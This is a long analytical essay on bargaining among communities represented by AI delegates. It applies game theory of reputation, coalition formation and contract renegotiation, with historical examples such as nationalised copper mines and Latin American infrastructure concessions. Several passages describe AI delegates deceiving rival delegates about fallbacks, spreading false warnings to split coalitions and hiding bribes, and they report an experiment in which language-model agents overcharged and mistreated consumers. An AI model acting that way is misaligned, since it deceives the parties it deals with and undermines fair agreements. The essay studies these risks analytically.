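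The classic case is a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store money, so in the last town it would give in. Everyone can foresee this, so the store has no reputation to protect in the second-to-last town, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that if competitors think there is a slight chance that the store always fights, even an ordinary store will fight early on to maintain that belief. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later proved that in a wide class of games without a last round, a sufficiently patient party earns nearly as much as if it could commit in advance to its preferred way of acting.

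The 100-unit example shows what it takes to build such a reputation. Each side gets 40 without a deal, and an even split gives each 50. A community wants to be known for never taking less than 55. Each newcomer deals with it once and can accept 45 or insist on 50. Insisting gets the newcomer 50 if the community gives way and 40 if it holds firm, so accepting is better if the newcomer thinks the community is more than 50 percent likely to hold firm.

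Suppose newcomers start with a 1 percent belief that the community is immovable. Each time a newcomer thinks the community is less than 50 percent likely to hold firm, and it does, that belief at least doubles. This can happen at most six times before newcomers start accepting 45. The community loses 10 units in each failed deal and gains 5 in every later one, so it recovers its losses within twelve more deals.

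A community loses much more building a greedier reputation. Newcomers would accept 41, leaving the community 59, only if they were 90 percent sure it would hold firm. The community might have to go through 43 failed deals first, and would then need 48 successful ones to make up the loss. If two communities both build such a reputation, they make no deal with each other and fall back to 40 each.

A delegate that is hard to manipulate can get its community better terms in the same way, since rivals have less reason to try bluffs that have already failed against it. Being known as even slightly better at resisting pressure could then improve its terms in deals where nobody applies pressure.

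### When a name for manipulation costs more than it earns

A reputation for manipulation drives partners away. Suppose deception gets the manipulator 55 instead of 50, and partners who discover it never deal with the manipulator again, which leaves it with 40. If d is its discount factor, deceiving in every deal pays only if the chance of discovery per deal is below

(1 − d) / (2d).

With a discount factor of d = 0.99, honesty is the better choice if the chance of discovery is above about 0.5 percent. With d = 0.9, the threshold is 5.6 percent. A patient party should therefore stay honest even if discovery is rare. But for false claims about distant galaxies, the chance of discovery may be close to zero for millions of years.

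The threat to leave also has to be believable. A deceived partner that got 45 still did better than its fallback, so it loses by leaving if it has nobody else to trade with. It will probably come back and give less weight to the manipulator's claims, which removes the manipulator's edge without otherwise punishing it.

AI delegates may not impose even that penalty. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played experts and consumers over 16 rounds. The expert, like a mechanic or a doctor, could provide too little treatment or too much, or overcharge. Repeated dealings did little to keep the experts honest, because the consumers did not enforce honesty.

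In the same experiments, adding a reputation mechanism led experts whose instructions favoured total welfare to undertreat and overcharge less often but to give unnecessary treatment more often. Total income reached $405 when experts had that objective, compared with $150 to $320 when experts were self-interested or had no stated objective. A community that counts on its delegate to punish cheats would have to train or instruct it to do so.

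### Why reputations fade

Partners often have only imperfect evidence of how a party behaved. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that in such cases a party cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would not choose without a reputation to protect.

Their example is easy to apply to bargaining. A long-lived party acts honestly or cheats, and each partner trusts it or stays on guard. Honesty with a trusting partner earns the party 2, and cheating that partner earns it 3. If the partner is on guard, honesty earns 0 and cheating earns 1. Partners can't see whether the party cheated, only a good or bad sign. Suppose the sign is good 90 percent of the time after honesty and 50 percent of the time after cheating. A patient party that everyone knows to be an opportunist can average at most 1.75. If partners think it might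 be the kind of party that never cheats, it can expect an average close to 2, measured from the start of the game.

That gain does not last, because a party with a well-established reputation has little to lose by cheating once. Suppose a partner is 99 percent sure that the party is unfailingly honest and believes an opportunist would cheat half the time. One bad sign lowers the partner's confidence only to 97 percent, so it keeps trusting. Repeated cheating erodes that trust slowly. If an opportunist cheats in one deal out of ten, and partners know that opportunists behave this way, their confidence typically falls from 99 to 50 percent after about 570 deals. Never cheating would not be stable either. Partners would then expect honesty from both types and ignore bad signs, so the opportunist would again have nothing to lose by cheating.

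With perfect monitoring, a single lapse reveals what kind of party someone is, and a reputation can last. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations can endure if something keeps renewing doubt about what kind of party it is. For communities that bargain through AI, each new model would renew that doubt. Partners would again learn from the new delegate's good behaviour, but they would learn less about it from its predecessor's record.

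Partners may also see what a party did without seeing why. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky 2024) models a party that tries to become known for fighting back only when attacked. Others see how often it fights but not whether an attack came first, so a party that fights half the time might be retaliating or acting at random. A community that breaks off talks whenever its delegate detects a trick has the same problem, because outsiders see only the walkouts.

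Luo and Wolitzky show that if fighting harms a patient party less after a real attack than without one, others can infer that its fights are mostly retaliation, and it is sure of at least the payoff from its best fixed policy. If fighting harms it more after a real attack, its reputation can fail to secure that payoff. Suppose the party reads its opponent correctly 95 percent of the time and peace is worth 1. When an unprovoked fight lowers its payoff by 0.6 and retaliation lowers it by 0.3, the party gets at least 0.95. When retaliation lowers it by 0.7 instead, the party gets only about 0.72 if others think it unlikely to be committed to its policy. A community that depends heavily on one trading partner may be in the second situation, since it has the most to lose by breaking off with the rival most likely to trick it.

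### A single deal with no sequel

All these results require enough later deals to make building a reputation worthwhile. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games that the players' actions can end permanently. This risk can make reputation useless even to a very patient party whose every action is visible. Reputation regains its full value if the game is likely enough to continue that future rewards can sustain the behaviour, and if others who hold the same beliefs about the party treat it the same way.

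If a founding settlement leaves nothing more to negotiate, no later partner will reward a delegate for honesty in it or punish one for deceit. The parties can still look at how a delegate behaved in earlier, smaller deals, but that record is easy to misread. An opportunist has good reason to be honest in many minor bargains if that wins it trust in the settlement that divides the galaxies.

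## Coalitions of the other parties against the leader

A community that cannot match a rival's delegate can still look for allies, and it doesn't have to prove manipulation first. In the yard-sale model, the losing side needed about 15,500 deals to detect a 51 percent win rate, but anyone who can count holdings can see when one community has 40 percent of the resources and two others have 30 percent each.

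### Bidding for a partner

Suppose the leader, A, has 40 units of resources and the other two parties, B and C, have 30 each. Suppose also that the side with more resources wins any contest and then divides everything as it likes. A would beat B or C alone, but B and C together have 60, so they could take A's 40 and split it evenly, leaving each with 50.

A would have nothing, so it can make B a generous counter-offer and still gain. If B changes sides, A and B have 70 against C's 30, and A can give B 51 and keep 49. C would then get nothing, so it can offer B 52, or offer A 50 to drop B. The bidding has no natural end because, whatever the division, some two parties hold less than 100 between them and can both gain by taking the rest. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group would profit from overturning the *core*, and in this contest the core is empty.

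A's larger share does let it beat either rival alone, so it can defeat C if B stays neutral, while B and C can defeat A only by working together.

How much A must offer B depends on what B believes. The table covers the case where B trusts A's promise completely and expects to lose everything if C deserts.

| B's confidence that C will keep the pact | What the pact is worth to B | What A keeps if it just outbids the pact |
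|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 40 | 60 |
| 60% | 30 | 70 |
| 40% | 20 | 80 |

For every ten points by which A raises B's doubt about C, A can offer B 5 units less. B should also doubt A, because once C is gone, A with 70 units can overpower B with 30 and take the rest. Unless a contract binds A, any offer that leaves A with more than half is therefore worth nothing to B. To win B over with a small offer, A's delegate has to make B's delegate trust A more than it should and C less.

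A delegate that is good at manipulation is also good at splitting coalitions, because a pact depends on what the partners believe about each other's intentions, which nobody can check. The leader has to fool only one partner, so its advantage over the weakest delegate matters more than its average advantage. A false warning can also come true. If the leader's delegate privately tells B that C is wavering, and tells C the same about B, each has a reason to desert first.

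A pact among many small parties depends less on any one delegate. Suppose A has 40 percent and six others have 10 percent each, so A must win over two of them to pass half. If A has a 10 percent chance of persuading each party, independently, the six-party pact survives 89 percent of the time. A two-party pact, which fails if A persuades either member, survives 81 percent of the time. If the chance is 30 percent, the six-party pact survives less often than the two-party pact, 42 percent of the time compared with 49 percent. If all six parties use the same AI model, though, an argument that works on one will probably work on all.

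The leader can win partners with modest wants by giving up even less. If C wants only a single galaxy, A can promise it one, and B then faces A and C alone. The Milky Way deal that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for would give a leader with linear values allies who ask for little, and only other communities with linear values would have much reason to oppose it.

### What a majority can secure

Christiano's discussion of copying rests on Jessica Taylor's argument about how large a share a coalition can guarantee itself whatever its opponents do. *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* describes games in which each player chooses an action, unknown facts about the world may affect the result, and the players' shares add up to 1. The games are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

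Taylor first shows that a minority cannot guarantee itself any share. Suppose each player picks one of 100 numbers, and those who pick the most popular number share everything. A majority coalition can choose a number at random and have all its members pick it. Each outsider has a 1 percent chance of guessing the number, so the outsiders together expect at most 1 percent of the total.

A majority can do better. If k is a whole number above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. The coalition splits into k − 1 groups the size of the opposing side, and each group copies the opponents' strategy, as the 99 groups of humans do in Christiano's example. This leaves the opponents with an expected share of at most 1/k.

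| Leader's part of the players | What all the others together can secure |
|---|---|
| 25% | 75% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 49% | 50% |
| 51% | nothing |

The guarantee falls in steps because players left over after the groups form add nothing to it. If the leader has 40 percent, the others can form one group of the same size as the leader, with 20 percent left over.

A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible, and a small game shows why. Five communities each own a fifth of the total, and each picks red or blue. Those who pick the more popular colour hand everything to those who pick the other. Two allies who always pick different colours get at least half, whatever the other three do. The other three can therefore be held to half even though they started with 60 percent, so B and C cannot count on keeping their 60 percent.

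For value communities, the main assumptions are demanding:

- *A fixed total.* No party can destroy or enlarge what the parties are dividing.
- *Symmetry.* Only numbers count, so a community gains nothing from its location, its speed or the quality of its delegate.
- *Strategies that others can copy.* The coalition has to know what its opponents are doing. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on where a party stands, and that it isn't obvious how to translate one party's plan into another's circumstances.
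- *Loyalty.* No member of the majority goes over to the other side.

The argument requires less than it seems to, because the groups do not have to coordinate with each other. But B and C are each smaller than A, so they would have to pool resources to copy A's strategy even once. Christiano adds in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that a majority need not copy a minority at all, because it can stop the minority from doing harm.

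### Coalitions that hold without promises

Taylor's groups never turn on each other. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) models a society in which nothing prevents this. Each member has a certain amount of power, and no institution can enforce political promises. A ruling coalition must be strong enough to beat any challenger. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no group inside it could throw out the rest and then hold together.

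Suppose three parties have power 3, 4 and 5. Any two outweigh the third. But if the two weaker parties remove the strongest, the party with 4 then outweighs the party with 3 and removes it too. The weaker member of every possible pair can foresee being removed in the same way, so no pair forms and all three survive.

The same rule can bring down a leader. If a fourth party with power 10 joins the first three, whose combined power is 12, the three remove it even though it holds 45 percent of all the power. They can trust each other because no two of them could safely turn on the third. If the fourth party had power 13, it would outweigh the other three together and rule alone.

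If A, B and C hold shares of 40, 30 and 30, B and C can safely combine against A, since neither outweighs the other afterwards. If the shares are 40, 31 and 29, B would eliminate C after A, so C stays out of the coalition and all three keep their shares.

That stalemate protects everyone only while power stays fixed, as it does in the model. Suppose the leader has reached 49% of total power and is still growing, and the others have 26% and 25%. The smallest party expects its partner to remove it if the two of them defeat the leader. But if it waits, the leader will pass 50% and can remove both.

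If power consists of resources that can change hands, the two smaller parties can combine against the leader without leaving either able to overpower the other. They can divide the leader's 49 so that the stronger gets 24 and the weaker 25, which leaves each with 50. As in Chadefaux's account of disarmament, the stronger partner gives up an advantage so that the weaker one can trust it. The leader's bids are limited too. If the larger side always wins, the leader cannot safely give one of the smaller parties 51 and keep 49, because that party could then take everything.

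### Majority votes in every round

The parties might agree to vote on the division repeatedly. *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis 2001) models three legislators who divide a new dollar in every round. A randomly chosen legislator proposes a division, which passes with two votes. If the proposal fails, the previous round's division applies again.

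Suppose the first default splits a dollar 40–30–30 and the discount factor is 0.9. By Kalandrakis's formulas, whoever proposes first offers one partner 23 cents and keeps 77. The partner accepts less than its default share because a more lopsided division will let it win a vote for less when its own turn to propose comes.

The default is now 77–23–0. If either of the parties with money proposes next, it claims the whole dollar and wins the vote of the party with nothing. That party votes yes because it gets zero in this round either way, and if the proposal passes, two parties will have a default of zero, so it can take the whole dollar if chance picks it to propose in the following round. From then on, every proposer takes everything. The parties reach this point in at most two and a half rounds on average, from any starting division and with any discount factor. The published version, *A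 three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (2004), reaches the same result.

An early lead gives a party no advantage in this game. The party that starts with 40 can expect 32.6 percent of the discounted total over all rounds, and the other two can expect 33.7 percent each, because they pick the leader less often as a partner. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* extends the analysis to larger committees. After the first two rounds, each round's proposer takes everything, whatever each member's chance of proposing. A community whose delegate secures the right to propose 51 percent of the time therefore gets about 51 percent of the total over many rounds.

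Kalandrakis describes one equilibrium, and others exist, though all those he could characterise give the players the same payoffs. A more serious limit on applying the model to the far future is that the legislators receive a new dollar every round, whereas communities may divide the galaxies only once. If a settlement froze the division after ten rounds of such voting, the last proposer would own everything. Kalandrakis suggests his result helps explain why legislatures often debate budgets against a fixed default, such as zero spending, instead of last year's allocation.

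### Keeping a pact together

Repeated dealing can also hold allies together. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, give the example of Ann, Bella and Carol, who decide every month which two of them will share a room. Bella values sharing with Carol at 3, sharing with Ann at 2 and living alone at 1. She currently shares with Ann, and Carol wants Bella to share with her instead. But all three understand that if Bella leaves, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 every month after that, so she stays with Ann if her discount factor is at least one half.

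Suppose B and C have a pact that gives each of them 50 in every round. If A offers B all 100 for one round, and B expects to get nothing in later rounds if it accepts, B does better to refuse as long as its discount factor is above one half.

Ali and Liu find that punishments aimed at individual members can split almost any group whose members' interests differ at all. Threats of such punishment can therefore keep A and B from teaming up, but only if everyone can see who paid whom. If two parties can pay each other secretly, they can share their gains in a way that aligns their interests, and threatening to punish one of them no longer works. A's delegate could hide a bribe to B by overpaying for a galaxy that nobody knows how to value.

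Christiano worries that parties with simple, explicit goals could form an efficient coalition while everyone else struggles to cooperate. One of his remedies is for the others to concentrate their influence through a lottery. If B and C staked their 30 each on an even draw, the winner would hold 60, enough to outweigh A, and would have no partner for A to bribe. A community that values resources linearly loses nothing on average, since an even chance of 60 is worth 30, but one that wants only a single galaxy would risk losing it for almost no benefit.

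### How often states have balanced

International relations scholars have a long-standing theory that states combine against any power that threatens to dominate them. Kenneth Waltz, a leading proponent, wrote that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". However, most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe.

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory outside modern Europe. The same team's book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), presents eight case studies, including the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, Rome's Mediterranean and China's Warring States. The team concludes that the non-European evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power. In China, Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE, and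 Rome came to rule the entire Mediterranean.

Even in the modern period, whether other states combine against the leader depends on what kind of power it is. Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that states in Europe often combined against a would-be hegemon. States in the global maritime system did so much less often, and when one sea power became more dominant, fewer and smaller coalitions opposed it. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

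A leader that gains through slightly better terms of trade would provoke less opposition than one that seized resources, because its partners want to keep dealing with it and each contract looks voluntary. Such a leader resembles a sea power, but the comparison is loose, since states fear invasion in a way that communities with binding contracts might not.

Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* (2009) summarises a review of four books on the theory. The reviewer concludes that the evidence rules out strong versions of it but might be compatible with a weak one.

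### How long the others have

Suppose three communities start with equal shares, and the leader's holdings grow 1 percent per round relative to those of the other two. The leader reaches 40 percent after about 29 rounds and half after another 41. Beyond half, the other two together hold less than the leader, which can then extract further concessions, much as a state past Fearon's tipping point can. If the lead becomes obvious at 40 percent and there is one round a day, the other two have about six weeks to act before they can no longer stop the leader.

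Three communities dividing the long-term future could agree at the start, before anyone knows who will lead, that if any of them passes 40 percent, the other two will take back the excess. Because the trigger would be a share that everyone can see, the leader could not delay the response by pressuring two anxious delegates. The pact could keep a small bargaining advantage from growing into a share above 40 percent, but it would not affect a leader that stopped at 39 percent.

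The trigger for a coalition against the leader must be based on something everyone can count. Galaxies are easy to count but hard to value, so a leader could hold less than 40 percent of the galaxies but well over 40 percent of their total value. Computing power matters more in the early contest, but a community might be able to conceal some of what it has.

Binding contracts make such a pact reliable, but they would make the leader's bribes just as reliable. If B can sign an irrevocable contract with either A or C, the first good offer may decide which one B joins, and a community with a more persuasive delegate is more likely to make that offer. B and C are safer if they sign with each other before A gains an advantage.

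A founding settlement has no later rounds, so B and C could not wait to see a lead develop before forming a coalition. They would have to agree on a joint position before the talks began, when each might still expect to do well alone.

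## Renegotiating a lopsided settlement later

A community that entered the founding talks with a weak delegate and no allies might still hope to correct the terms later. It could work out where its delegate went wrong, train a better one or collect evidence that the other side lied.

But a renegotiation is another bargain, and by then the first deal has changed what each party holds. Fearon points out that almost every attempt at cooperation between states starts with a bargaining problem, which comes before enforcement, because the states could write the agreement in many ways and they disagree about which is best.

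### What the loser gains by learning the truth

In the earlier example, a delegate wrongly believed its side's fallback was 30 units instead of 40, so it accepted 45 of the 100 units and left the manipulator 55. Suppose the delegate's community later learns the truth. The agreement lets either side call for a review, but the old terms stay in force until both accept new ones.

In this case the discovery gains the loser nothing, because any increase in its share has to come from the manipulator, which can refuse and keep its 55. The loser could threaten to tear up the agreement and fight, but the threat isn't believable because a fight would bring it only 40, less than it has now. The threat would be believable if the lie had been bigger. A delegate that thought its fallback was 10 would have signed for 35, and its community would rather fight than keep that. A review of this kind therefore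 helps only communities that the first deal left worse off than they would have been without a deal.

If the agreement lapses instead, the two sides bargain again, and they fight if they can't agree. The table assumes that a fight still destroys 20 units and that the sides evenly split the surplus they see. Where the first deal has affected military strength, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources.

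| What has changed since the first deal | Loser's true fallback | Fallback its delegate believes in | Loser's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| The delegate knows the truth | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| The delegate knows the truth, but the odds now match the shares | 36 | 36 | 46 |
| The odds match the shares, and a new lie fools the delegate by 10 units | 36 | 26 | 41 |
| The delegate knows the truth, and the loser's odds have risen to 55 percent | 44 | 44 | 54 |

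Renegotiating helps the loser only if it has a better delegate or a better fallback than before. If the first deal weakened its fallback, even a delegate that can no longer be fooled wins back just one unit. With a delegate as gullible as the old one, the loser does worse than if it had left the agreement alone.

Small corrections can add up if the agreement lapses repeatedly. In the third row, each renewal closes a fifth of the remaining gap to an even split, so three renewals, or 60 years with 20-year terms, close about half of it. If a new lie fools the delegate by 10 units at every renewal, the share of the delegate's community instead falls from 45 to 41 to 37.8 and approaches 25.

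The winner might also want to reopen the deal. Thomas Schelling worried that once a country gives way, it cannot persuade anyone that it won't do so again. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, studied a country that can withdraw an offer its opponent has accepted and demand more, and found that it has no reason to do so.

Suppose two sides have even chances in a war over 100 units. Whoever wins, the proposer would lose 10 units by fighting and the other side would lose either 10 or 20, but only the other side knows which. It will therefore accept as little as 40 if it would lose 10, and as little as 30 if it would lose 20. If the proposer thinks the larger loss is more than two-thirds likely, its best offer is 30. If the other side accepts, the proposer learns that it would have lost 20 by fighting, but 30 was already the least that such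 an opponent would take.

This result depends on the other side knowing its own fallback. A delegate that has believed one lie about its fallback may believe another, so a manipulator can have good reason to reopen a deal it has won. A right to reopen talks is safer for the party with the smaller share if only that party can use it.

### Foreign companies and host governments

The best-known theory of how deals shift after signing is the *obsolescing bargain*, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in his 1971 book on multinational companies, *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries and has skills the host country lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it. Local firms learn the business, and the government may come to resent the profits leaving the country. The government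 can then raise taxes, impose new conditions or seize the mine. Scholars used the theory to explain the wave of nationalisations in the 1970s.

The company's fallback worsens from investing somewhere else to losing what it has built. The government's fallback improves, because it can now run the mine itself or find someone else to do it.

The pattern was less common than the theory suggested. According to Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, most scholars of international business had concluded that the theory was no longer useful, because companies usually kept their bargaining power. Car makers in Mexico even gained power after they arrived. The government was strongest when the car makers wanted access to its market, and weaker once they had ties to local suppliers and dealers and could promise more technology.

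Chile's government nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing. In Canada, oil companies defeated a new national energy policy by enlisting the American government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling investments.

Eden and colleagues want to keep the core of Vernon's theory, that the outcome depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but drop the assumption that power always moves towards the host.

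### Private companies and public services

Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, found that power shifted in the opposite direction. A concession is a contract that lets a private company run a public service, such as a water system or a toll road, usually for 15 to 30 years. He collected data on 942 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between the mid-1980s and 2000. He counted a change as a renegotiation only if it was significant and the contract had not provided for it.

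The parties had renegotiated 30 percent of the contracts, or 41.5 percent excluding telecommunications. The rate was 74 percent in water and sanitation. On average, the changes came 2.2 years after the award. Companies asked for them in 61 percent of cases, governments in 26 percent, and both together in the rest. The results mostly favoured the companies (see the table; percentages are of renegotiated contracts).

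| Term of the contract | Change that favoured the company | Change that went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices charged to users | 62% (raised) | 19% (lowered) |
| Timing of required investment | 69% (delayed) | 18% (brought forward) |
| Annual fee to the government | 31% | 17% |
| Value of assets on which the company earns a return | 46% | 22% |

Guasch blames many of these requests on companies that made unrealistic bids to win the contract and planned to improve the terms later. In one Latin American water auction, the winner offered several times as much as the next bidder, asked for a renegotiation shortly afterwards, and eventually abandoned the concession.

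Once a government awards a concession, the rival bidders are gone and the company knows far more about its costs than the government does. If the government refuses the company's request to change the terms, the concession may fail, which is politically embarrassing. Of 2,485 private infrastructure projects worldwide between 1990 and 2001, only 48 ended with the private company leaving. Governments could bargain harder where other companies offered the same service. Only about a tenth of electricity contracts changed.

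Guasch, Benitez and colleagues (2014), in *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts*, found that renegotiation in Latin America had become more common and was happening even sooner. By 2013 the renegotiation rate was 68 percent, and the average time to the first change was about one year.

Governments also reopened contracts for their own reasons. They led 84 percent of the changes to road concessions in Chile and 64 percent in Peru, but they did not necessarily gain from them. Most of the Chilean changes were for extra works, and two thirds involved a payment from public funds. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2005) point out in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* that a renegotiation started by a government can benefit both sides or just move gains from one to the other.

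Portugal's government probably won better terms on its road contracts. In 2013, after a financial crisis, it opened talks on 16 of them, planning to halt work in progress, reduce the contracts' scope and cut shareholders' returns. It expected to save 6.6 billion euros, or 22 percent of its payments. By September 2014, however, lenders had approved only five of the new contracts.

### Which side can do without the other

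A waterworks is as hard to move as a copper mine, so sunk investment cannot explain why the Chilean government gained and so many other governments lost. The difference is what each side could do if the relationship ended. Chile could take over the mines and sell the copper, whereas a city needs water every day and may have nobody else to run the pipes. A company two years into a 25-year contract has also probably made only part of its promised investment, so it can threaten to withhold the rest.

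A community that lost out in a founding settlement would have the leverage of Vernon's host government only if the winner depended on something the loser controlled, such as chip factories or launch sites on its territory. Distant galaxies would not give it that leverage, because once the winner's probes had settled them, the loser would have no access to anything the winner built there.

Moral trade would give the loser a little leverage. In the earlier example, sharing galaxies raised the larger community's value from 90 to 92 and the smaller community's from 10 to 12. If the smaller community stopped cooperating, it would lose about 17 percent of its value, and the larger would lose about 2 percent.

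The possibility of renegotiation also changes the first deal. Guasch warns that when bidders expect to renegotiate a contract, it may go to the company that is best at renegotiating rather than the one that would provide the service most cheaply. A community with a skilled delegate could likewise accept modest founding terms, as long as they include a later review in which it expects to gain more.

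Contracts that nobody reopens are not necessarily fair. Outside telecommunications, 8 percent of concessions awarded without competition were renegotiated, compared with 46 percent of those awarded by competitive bidding. Guasch's explanation is that companies that negotiated alone with the government got such good terms at the start that they had little reason to ask for more.

His main remedy is to hold companies to their bids, even if some of them walk away. That makes sense when competition set the original terms. No auction sets the terms of a founding settlement, so the same rule would protect whichever side had the better delegate.

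Some of his other proposals would transfer more easily. He would list in the contract the events that allow a renegotiation, have outside experts review each request, and charge applicants a fee that is refunded if they succeed. Oversight also seems to matter. Parties renegotiated 17 percent of contracts where a regulatory agency existed and 61 percent where there was none, though countries with an agency may differ in other ways that explain part of the gap.

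### Agreements with an end date

The parties could also agree in advance to bargain again. Forethought suggests that an early deal between great powers might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commit the parties to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if leaders misjudge what they are signing or do not fully trust the AI advice they receive. By Fearon's logic, a shorter deal would also be easier to sign, because each side has less to gain by holding out for better terms.

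Forethought's example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and the review provision may have made the treaty possible. But the treaty did not expire after 30 years, and it is still in force. A party that regretted its terms could ask for changes, but it could not end the old terms by refusing to renew them.

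According to Forethought, an expiry date gives the loser a real chance to correct the terms, but whoever is stronger when the deal ends will set the new ones. Forethought adds that the parties may race for a stronger position as the date approaches, which could unravel the original deal.

The earlier example of two great powers competing for 10,000 units shows how large this loss could be. The powers start with even odds of taking everything, and each values every tenfold increase in resources equally. They agree on an even split that expires after 20 years. By then, they expect one of them to have a 90 percent chance of winning, but they don't know which. If they split the surplus equally at renewal, the stronger side will get about 7,000 units and the weaker about 3,000. Today each power values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 4,590 units, compared with 5,000 under a permanent even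 split. If they instead expect the stronger side to have a 99 percent chance of winning, the figure falls to about 2,050.

These figures exclude the resources lost to the race itself and whatever each side gets before the deal expires. They suggest that a community should prefer a temporary deal if it fears its delegate would get less than 4,590 units in a permanent one, provided that it expects to have a sound delegate by renewal and that the first deal does not affect the odds.

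It is hard to design a temporary deal that doesn't affect the parties' bargaining power when it ends. Resources that are useful within 20 years, such as computing power and factories, are the most likely to decide who is stronger at that point. If a temporary deal covered them, an early mistake could weaken the loser's position in the talks over everything else. Dividing the distant galaxies first would avoid this problem, but then delegates would make the largest decision when they had the least experience.

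### Undoing a contract in court

Within a country, someone who signed a bad contract can sometimes ask a court to release them. Forethought names three grounds:

- *Unconscionability.* The terms are so one-sided, and one party obtained them so unfairly, that the court refuses to enforce them.
- *Duress.* One party signed because of an improper threat.
- *Mistake.* The parties were wrong about a basic fact, as when a farmer sells a cow cheaply because both sides wrongly believe that it cannot breed.

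If poor judgement alone were enough to reopen a deal, nobody could rely on a contract, because almost anyone who regretted one could claim to have judged it badly. For example, people whose houses had not burned down could ask for their insurance premiums back.

These grounds would cover some forms of manipulation. A community that gave up resources because Alice threatened to mistreat animals could claim duress. Courts also undo contracts obtained by fraud, which might cover a lie about a fallback if the victim could prove it. But a delegate that conceded too much after an extreme opening offer was not deceived or threatened, and no court would call a 51–49 split unconscionable. The small advantages that can compound over many deals would therefore be the hardest to challenge.

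Great powers have no such court, but they could write grounds for release into their agreement. A Forethought paper suggests a clause that cancels a deal if an agreed future AI model judges it ill-conceived. The paper calls this an easy win but notes that a voluntary clause does little for the people most likely to make disastrous deals. The parties would also have to negotiate which model to use and how to word its question, and a weak delegate could lose again there.

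### Enforcing a reopening against the leader

Even if the loser has a good case and a review clause or an AI judge supports it, someone still has to make the party with most of the resources give some of them up.

One candidate for enforcing later reviews is the AI-run military that Forethought proposes great powers build together to enforce their deals. In the past, a force strong enough to do that would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks an AI-run force might avoid this problem, because both sides would design it and could check that nobody had tampered with it. The force would need instructions to enforce reviews as well as shares, and the loser's delegate would have to obtain those instructions in the same talks where it accepted poor terms.

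The loser could also keep some means of harming the leader. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable. Forethought suggests that rivals in an AI race might each keep a way to disable the other's capabilities, though doing so would set back their own. The loser would need to make refusing a review worse for the leader than granting one, which might be possible without being able to win a war. But once the leader had refused, carrying out the threat would only harm the loser further. The leader might not believe the threat unless the loser had handed the decision to an AI system bound to retaliate, and the leader would need some way to inspect that system. The leader might also secretly develop a defence.

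A gentler approach is to make the parties depend on each other. European countries gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict between them less likely. Two communities that shared chip factories and launch sites would each have something the other could not easily replace. The weaker one would then have leverage over its partner, as Vernon's host governments had over foreign mining companies.

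Leaving resources undivided is easier than taking them back. If the founding settlement divides only 40 of the 100 units, a deceived delegate that gets 45 percent receives 18. If its community then gets an even split of the other 60, it ends with 48. The leader could still seize the undivided part, so this works best while neither side can seize it alone.

All of these protections are strongest before the probes leave. Until then, the loser may still control launch sites that the leader needs, and other communities may still be able to join the loser. A review 30 years after the launch would come when the leader no longer needed those sites.
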